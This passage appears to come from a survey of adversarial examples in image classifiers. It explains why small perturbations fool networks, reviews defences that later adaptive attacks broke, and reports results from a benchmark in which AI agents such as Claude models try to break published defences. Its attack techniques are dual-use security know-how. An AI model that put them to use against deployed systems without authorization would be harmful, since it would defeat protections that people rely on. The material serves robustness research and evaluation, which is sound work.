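### Printed pictures and road signs

Until 2016, researchers had fed their altered images to neural networks as digital files. Kurakin and colleagues printed theirs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the network. They had not adjusted the images for the printer or the camera, but a large fraction still fooled the network. The conditions were fairly easy, since the lighting was normal indoor lighting and the camera pointed almost straight at the page. However, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reported that, in a test with six pictures, printing destroyed the effect of ordinary attacks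 that changed pixel values by up to 16 levels. Attacks that took the printing into account succeeded, often reducing accuracy to zero.

Other researchers altered physical objects. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers designed to make a classifier misread a stop sign from different viewpoints. With the stickers on, a road-sign classifier gave the intended wrong answer for every laboratory photograph and for 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. But the altered signs did not fool the object detectors tested in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). An object detector has to find a sign in a whole scene as well as name it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that attackers who alter objects have to tamper with every object they want the system to get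 wrong, and proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead.

### Attackers who don't need to hide the change

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could also cover it or remove it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who study a set of attack rules in the name of security should describe at least one plausible situation where those rules apply, even if only roughly. The only rule for which they had no convincing situation was that the change must be invisible. The panda and ostrich images were striking because nobody could see the change, but the stickers on the stop sign were clearly visible.

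The 2013 PDF experiment is closer to a real threat, because malware has to keep working but can look different. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords, a limit based on effort rather than on what a person would notice.

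## 2014 to 2026: why the boundary lies so close to ordinary inputs

By 2014, attackers could reliably find misclassified images almost identical to ordinary ones, but nobody had a good explanation for why such images existed. Many researchers suspected that neural networks were too nonlinear, with boundaries so irregular that misclassified inputs lay scattered among correctly classified ones. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, have the same problem. Researchers later proposed explanations based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns that networks learn, and the amount of training data. These explanations have different implications for what retraining can achieve, so defenders have a practical reason to care which is right.

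### Many small effects add up

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 features, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An ordinary input scores 2, and the boundary is at 0. An attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every other feature by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 changes lower it by 2 and bring the input to the boundary.

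If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The calculated change moves the score 100 times as far, and 100 is the square root of the number of features. A random change would have to move the score by 100 times its typical amount to cross the boundary, so a defender could test a billion random changes without seeing one error.

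If a classifier has *n* features and the average size of a weight is *m*, an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can move the score by ε*mn*. This change in the score grows with the number of features, even though no feature changes by more than ε.

The boundary is close both because the input has many features and because, in an ordinary input, the features' contributions to the score mostly cancel out, leaving a score of only 2 in the example. If every feature had size 1 and the same sign as its weight, the score would be 100, and the attacker would have to change each feature by 1 instead of 0.02.

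Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square root also applies to straight-line distance. With *d* dimensions, the boundary is typically about √*d* times farther away in a random direction than by the shortest route, which in the example means about 200 units instead of 2. If an attacker can only combine *m* randomly chosen directions, the distance is about √(*d*/*m*) times the shortest one. A mostly random change can therefore still be dangerous, since with 100 random directions the attacker in the example needs only about 20 units.

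Their result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four image networks, the average measured distance was within 10% of the prediction for values of *m* between a hundredth and a quarter of *d*. For ImageNet photographs, the factor for a random direction is about 400, which is why random noise has to be plainly visible before it fools a network. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same square-root law for other kinds of noise, in the case of linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

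If this explanation is right, training on random noise should help little, since the noise hardly ever moves the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on digits altered by that method reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

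The explanation is less complete for neural networks. A large enough network can compute a function that separates the classes and is flat around every training example, which a linear score cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks behave linearly because their designers choose nearly linear units, which are easier to train, and because the ordinary training objective does not include resistance to attack.

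### A small error region can be close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with a known answer instead of photographs. Each input has 500 features and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere each input is on.

A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere, which kept the right answer the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting positions. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

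In three dimensions, an error region covering 1% of a sphere can be a small cap around the north pole, about 1.27 from the equator. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap has to reach almost that far to cover 1%. Its edge is then about 0.10 from the equator, and therefore close to most of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved that a cap is the best case for the defender. For any classifier, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

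Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of features and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√500, or 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 4.75/√500, or 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did, so the theorem did not apply. With a million training examples, well over half were outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because coefficients that were too high and too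 low cancelled each other out. An attacker avoids the cancellation by moving the point along the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

Even when the researchers started from coefficients that were all correct, further training lowered the average loss but let the attack find errors again after 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the spheres, so a classifier for this data need not be vulnerable, and high dimension only ensures that any errors it does make lie close to ordinary inputs.

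Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples, because real data may be more structured. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one photograph at a time and studying copies with random noise added. The distribution of the noise is known exactly, regardless of how photographs are distributed.

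For a linear classifier, the distance *d* from the original image to the nearest error follows from how often the classifier gets the noisy copies wrong:

*d* = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with σ = 0.1 a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original image. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer.

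Neural networks came close to this prediction on most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. In one example, a typical noisy copy of a panda image was about 31 units from the original, and a network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". But the formula predicts such an error 0.246 units from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189.

A related theorem holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. For that distance to double, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million. The theorem is about the noisy copies, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the original photograph. This line of research also doesn't explain why networks get noisy photographs wrong.

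### Fifty ways across the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, then the shortest change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in random mixtures of these directions too. This is strong evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated pockets, which an attacker could reach only by finding exactly the right direction.

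The boundary has to curve to be close to an image in 50 directions at right angles to one another. If a boundary is flat, every direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, an image has at most nine flat boundaries around it, which could account for at most nine of the 50 directions.

The apparent conflict with the nearly flat boundaries in the earlier experiments may come from the choice of directions. Those experiments relied largely on random directions and random noise, and Paiton and colleagues found much more curvature in the directions that an attack picks out than in random ones. The 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available. Each comes from an approximate search, so the true distances may be shorter.

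*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) bases its explanation on a similar idea. It proposes that the set of inputs a network recognizes as one class extends in far too many dimensions, and that a robust network would need sets that extend in fewer.

Paiton and colleagues also measured networks after adversarial training, in which the defender trains on inputs that an attack has made as hard as possible for the current classifier. The boundary was flatter and further from the inputs. The training method affected both properties much more than the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary images did.

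### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exist because classifiers learn patterns that do predict the label, whereas the explanations so far attribute them to something the classifier gets wrong. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and a faint texture spread across the whole image may predict "cat" as well as ears do.

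They define a pattern as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, there are two conditions:

- The pattern is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make *y* · *f*(*x*) as low as possible.

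A pattern that meets only the first condition is useful but fragile. It helps on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse it.

To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a network normally.
2. They gave each training image a new label, and altered the image slightly until the network agreed with that label. A picture of a cat might become a "dog" to the network while still looking like a cat to people.
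3. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
4. They tested the second network on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, for example labeling every cat "dog". The table shows the second network's accuracy on ordinary images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
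|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more informative, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would label ordinary cats "dogs" and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the slight alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in real pictures of dogs.

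Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using an adversarially trained network to make images that kept the patterns it relied on and little else that was useful. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly robust, while one trained on images made with an ordinary network had almost no robustness. Both were trained the same way, so the data must be part of the cause.

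Fragile patterns would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the altered images were the easiest to fool with examples made for the original network.

### Replies to the mislabelled-images experiment

Several researchers published replies in August 2019, most with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of robust patterns. He trained a classifier that could use only ten robust patterns. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained on the random-label set, but only 6.8% when trained on the fixed-rule set, which is worse than guessing. Robust patterns therefore explain some of the random-label figure, but the objection doesn't apply to the fixed-rule figure.

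*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images was 49.7% accurate on ordinary images. Wallace concluded that the wrong answers contained information about the first network, so the second partly copied it.

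In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that something like copying takes place. They argued that it could produce an accurate network only if the copied patterns were useful, which was their point.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples without useful patterns. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. His examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his examples, the resulting network was 2.5% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% when the examples came from the standard attack.

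So some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that removing the quirks won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's result also supports them against Wallace, because Nakkiran's examples were also labelled with a network's wrong answers, yet the new network learned almost nothing useful from them.

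The fragile patterns may have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a rival cause in its title. In superposition, a network stores more patterns than it has units, so the patterns overlap and can interfere with each other.

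### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate. An invented example shows how that can happen. Each input has 10,000 features. Every feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, but random variation with a standard deviation of 5 hides the difference in any single feature. The defender reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then sets each feature's weight to its average across all the training examples.

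With one training example, about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier still gets more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs right, because the errors in the weights cancel out over 10,000 features. A typical input scores about 10,000 on the correct side of the boundary. But an attacker who may change each feature by 0.5 can exploit every weight, including those with the wrong sign, and move the score about 20,000 toward the wrong side, so almost every attack succeeds.

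With 25 training examples, the weights are much closer to 1. The same attacker can move the score by only about 5,800, and almost every attack fails. Ordinary accuracy was nearly perfect throughout, so the defender could not tell from it that more data was needed. The ellipsoid network, trained on a million points, also had a weakness that ordinary accuracy did not reveal.

Overfitting, or learning the accidents of a particular training set, can do similar damage even when the task is easy. Nakkiran used images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran's network was still robust after one pass through the data. After he trained it until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough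 to alter its answer on almost every test image.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

More data doesn't help if the most accurate classifier is fragile. Suppose one feature indicates the right class 90% of the time, and no permitted change can alter what it indicates. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 can reverse the means, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

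The defender can rely on the strong feature and be right 90% of the time, with or without an attack, or use the weak features and be right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for one kind of data, high ordinary accuracy necessarily brings low robust accuracy (recounted in Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*).

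Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020 that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated. If inputs from different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier can assign each input's label to every point within the budget of that input without conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary and only adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust.

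It is less clear whether the reply settles the matter for photographs, because separation has to hold for every input that could occur and a dataset contains only a sample. In the example with weak features, random variation puts any two sampled inputs far apart, yet accuracy and robustness still conflict. Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, the defender has to find it from limited data.

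Zhang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the classes shade into each other and some inputs are truly ambiguous. They measure how much more often a classifier errs under attack than the best possible classifier errs without one. This excess is at most the sum of two quantities, and at least half of it:

- the classifier's excess errors on unaltered inputs
- the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of the boundary

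More data reduces the first quantity, but the second can't always be made small, because the best boundary may run through a region full of inputs. In the worst case, some of the excess remains even if the defender knows the data distribution exactly.

Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack can also require different boundaries. For ordinary accuracy, the boundary should follow every small bend in the edge of the region where one class is more likely than the other. Each bend makes the boundary longer and puts more inputs within an attacker's reach, so a defender who expects attacks should smooth out some of the bends. In an example with one feature, a million training examples and an attack that can move the feature by a thousandth of its range, the lowest achievable excess error under attack is about 0.006, leaving out constant factors. It is at least about 0.01 for a defender who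 insists on the best rate for ordinary accuracy.

These results assume that inputs fill the whole space of possible feature values, but photographs occupy only a small part of it. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that the conflict can be milder when the data has a simple underlying structure.

### What retraining should achieve under each explanation

Most of these explanations are compatible. The weak features in the last example are both useful and fragile, and they are dangerous because their small effects add up. The results on noise apply whatever causes the errors. The fixed-rule experiment shows that overfitting doesn't explain everything, and Nakkiran's examples show that useful patterns don't either. But the explanations lead to different expectations about retraining.

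| Main cause | Retraining on more ordinary data | Retraining on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small effects add up | Little change | Helps if the classifier can learn a score that is flat near ordinary inputs |
| Rare errors in high dimensions | Helps slowly, since errors must become extremely rare | Helps slowly, for the same reason |
| Useful but fragile patterns | Little change, since the patterns really do predict the label | Helps, because the patterns stop predicting the label |
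| Too little data, or overfitting | Helps | Helps, though new ordinary data may be enough |
| Classes that overlap within the budget | Helps only up to a limit | Adds robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy |

The drop from 89.4% to 17.9% on altered digits and the more distant boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured both support retraining on attacked inputs, but neither result shows that retraining can eliminate the vulnerability. If the boundary is close in 50 directions, retraining on examples from one of them may leave the attacker 49 others that require nearly as small a change to the input.

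Retraining can also let attackers corrupt the classifier, as it did with the spam filter POPFile. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-rule experiment also shows how to poison training data. By imperceptibly altering every CIFAR-10 training image and leaving all the labels correct, an attacker could make the retrained network give a chosen wrong label, such as "bird" for a cat, to 43.7% of ordinary images, though few real attackers could alter a whole training set.

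## 2016 to 2026: defences tested by attackers who know them

To stop small changes from fooling a network, a defender has to move the decision boundary away from ordinary inputs. Many published defences left the boundary roughly where it was and only made it harder for the attacks of the time to find. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

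### Defensive distillation

In 2015, Papernot and others proposed defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner later designed their attack to test. It relies on the formula that turns a network's class scores *z* into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds in three steps:

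1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Relabel the training images with that network's probabilities, so that a digit might be 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on the new labels at the same temperature, then use it at a temperature of 1.

The softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting. On handwritten digits, distillation cut the success rate of a leading targeted attack to 0.45%.

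Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this result to the size of the network's scores. Training divides the second network's scores by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. After training, the division is dropped and the scores stay large. Suppose an ordinary network scores "seven" 3 points above "one", which gives "one" a probability of about 5%. After distillation the lead is about 300 points and the probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which the network's arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability is still zero if the image changes slightly, so its gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to alter the image. But the boundary is where the two scores are equal, and multiplying both by 100 doesn't move it.

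The leading attack failed for a related reason. It used scores instead of probabilities, and looked for pixels that raised the target class's score while lowering the total of the others. It would reject a useful pixel because it raised a very unlikely class's score from −40 to −20, although that change has practically no effect on the classifier's answer. Larger scores made this flaw much worse.

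Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to use probabilities, which they computed after dividing the scores by 100. With one more small adjustment, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed about 45 pixels on average. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but distillation clearly added little or no protection.

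That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This was weak evidence, because that method needs the sign of each derivative, and a derivative rounded to zero has no sign. A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack that succeeded against distilled networks every time.

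Other defenders tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such schemes from seven recent papers and broke them all by choosing a suitable loss function for each. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Their designers had relied on differences between adversarial and ordinary images that turned out to be specific to particular attacks.

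### Hiding the direction to the boundary

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this kind of failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence obfuscates gradients if its design keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them.

The two-feature spam filter from the first section shows how little this can achieve. It flags a message when 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 is above zero. Suppose the defender now rounds both features to whole numbers before computing the score. A small change to the message at (4, 2) no longer affects the score, so the gradient there is zero. But a spammer can ignore the rounding when choosing a direction and move the message to (2.8, 0.4), as before. The filter rounds this to (3, 0), which scores −1, and lets the message through. The nearest message that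 passes is now about 1.6 units away instead of 2, so rounding has made the filter slightly easier to fool.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Accuracy reported by the designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has no useful slope | Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
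| Stochastic | The gradient varies at random from one calculation to the next | Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous over a long chain of calculations | PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up the image | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 into the same row, 1111110000, so this small change has no effect. The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if each digit changed gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. This gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction, though the attack may need more steps. If a defence only cleans up the image, the attacker can often calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

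An attacker deals with a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over many of its random choices. When the resizing defence was introduced, its designers tested it against attacks that used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

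Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The researchers could not reduce the reported accuracy of the other two, which used forms of adversarial training.

Combining a weak defence with adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had never trained on the harder examples.

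Some test results suggest that something is wrong with the attack used to test a defence. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that fails under those conditions must be faulty. An attack that uses the network's internals should also do at least as well as one that doesn't. In the published results for thermometer encoding, however, the direct attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples made on a different network reduced it to 67%.

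### What counts as an adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker knows the finished defence and, in the words of Athalye and colleagues, "is only restricted by the threat model". If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to be free to start again, because the earlier test covered only the old version. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that security researchers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who refines an attack through repeated queries. An attacker can do that without knowing how the defence works.

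An attacker may also try several methods on each input and keep whichever works. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first five of ten images and another fools it on the last five. Testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both can fool the classifier on all ten images. The defender should therefore count an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack.

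### Thirteen more defences

Almost no defence papers reported adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this change had helped. They broke all of them using only well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

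One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to make gradients unreliable. In each layer, only the units with the largest values pass them on, and the rest output zero. If two units have values of 5.0 and 4.9 and only one can be passed on, a tiny change to the image can switch which one it is and change the values in later layers. Combined with adversarial training, this defence reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

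Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard gradient attack for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the scores changed as they moved away from an ordinary image, and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient described only the flat stretch the image was on, so it was no guide to the scores beyond the next jump.

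The attackers therefore averaged the gradient over a wider area. At each step they calculated it for 20,000 noisy copies of the image, using random noise with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget, and took the average. The jumps mostly cancelled out, leaving the overall slope. After 100 such steps, or two million gradient calculations per image, accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training without the extra defence would have left the network much more robust.

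The designers had also tested their network with examples made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack possible without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two copies with the same design can differ greatly internally, and that even the best attacks of this type typically succeed less than half the time. The test was therefore unlikely to disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

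Another of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, relies on the same assumption as the detectors of 2017. It adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the scores shift too much. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop right beside the boundary, where noise easily flips the answer. Attacks that maximise the loss go much further and make the network unusually confident, but noise then lowers that confidence, and the method detects this shift too. The paper reported that the method caught 71.4% of adversarial examples.

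Tramèr and colleagues aimed between these extremes by altering the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The network then gave the wrong answer every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, a lower rate than that at which it mistakenly rejects ordinary images.

### A standard minimum test

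Designing an attack for every new defence takes expertise and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run without any settings to adjust. Two follow the gradient and halve their step size when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

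One of the gradient attacks uses a loss designed to avoid the problem with distillation. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, the loss divides the correct class's lead over the second-placed class by its lead over the third. With scores of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for ostrich, this gives 2/7. Multiplying every score by 100 still gives 2/7, so inflating the scores doesn't hide the gradient. Against one defence, the attack left accuracy at 89.48% with the usual loss and reduced it to zero with the new one.

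Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They present AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

AutoAttack, the standard test, probably overstated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all defence. The designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for one version, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. RobustBench also lists a lower figure of 7.40%, which came mainly from restarting Square Attack 30 times, and notes that an attack tailored to the defence left 0.16% on a related network.

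RobustBench also shows how the standard test can give a network a higher score for useless additions. Each row of the table describes a component that researchers added to an adversarially trained network.

| Addition | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
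| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions looked like improvements under AutoAttack, but under better attacks each modified network did worse than the one it was built from. The better attacks were simple, and the one on MeanSparse just replaced the added component's gradient with a usable one. Against Stable Neural ODE, the attacker only had to add adversarial examples made on the original network.

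### Searching for the attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that experts tend to combine the same few components: an attack method with its settings, a loss function, and changes to the network such as removing a layer or substituting a gradient.

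The program first looks for a change to the network that makes it easier to attack. It then tries 64 combinations of the attack's other components on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. Finally, it searches for further attacks that work on the images the first attack missed.

The program did much better than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, fooling the network on an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images. The largest gain was on a defence with a detector, which kept 77.64% accuracy against AutoAttack and 31.6% against its designers' best attack, but 26.87% against a sequence of eight attacks chosen by the program. On five of the best adversarially trained networks, the results of the program and AutoAttack differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. AutoAttack therefore seems fairly reliable for testing plain adversarial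 training, but much less reliable for testing defences that add something new.

Computing time also mattered. With perturbations of up to 4/255, AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with 64.91% accuracy. Yao and colleagues' program did little better at first, but it reduced accuracy to 17.70% when they let each attack run for up to 30 seconds per image.

The program can only combine components that people have given it. Yao and colleagues tested this limit by removing the method that experts had used to reduce the accuracy of k-winners-take-all under attack to 0.16%. The program found another attack, which reduced accuracy to 2.31%. On a different defence, it reduced accuracy to 3.07%, while experts had reduced it to zero. The program came close to the experts' results without their key idea, but Yao and colleagues still thought that automatic methods could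 not invent truly new attacks.

AI agents that write their own code are less restricted. AutoAdvExBench gives an agent the code of a defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of normal. In the March 2025 version, the benchmark contained 51 defences as researchers had released or reimplemented them, and 24 that experts had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported these results:

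| Agent | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents did almost equally well on the textbook defences, but the newer agent broke more than twice as many real defences as the older one. Results on textbook exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will handle real research code.

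The March version shows where one agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run properly and obtained a gradient for 22 of them. A single step along the gradient worked for 13, and an attack with many steps broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had begun to attack. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent also had difficulty with obfuscated gradients, and never worked out how to repair a gradient that pointed in a useless direction.

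Some of the defences already had published attacks, which might have been in the language models' training data. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't raise its success rate much. The results don't prove that every broken defence is worthless, since the benchmark may use simplified versions of the defences or poor settings.

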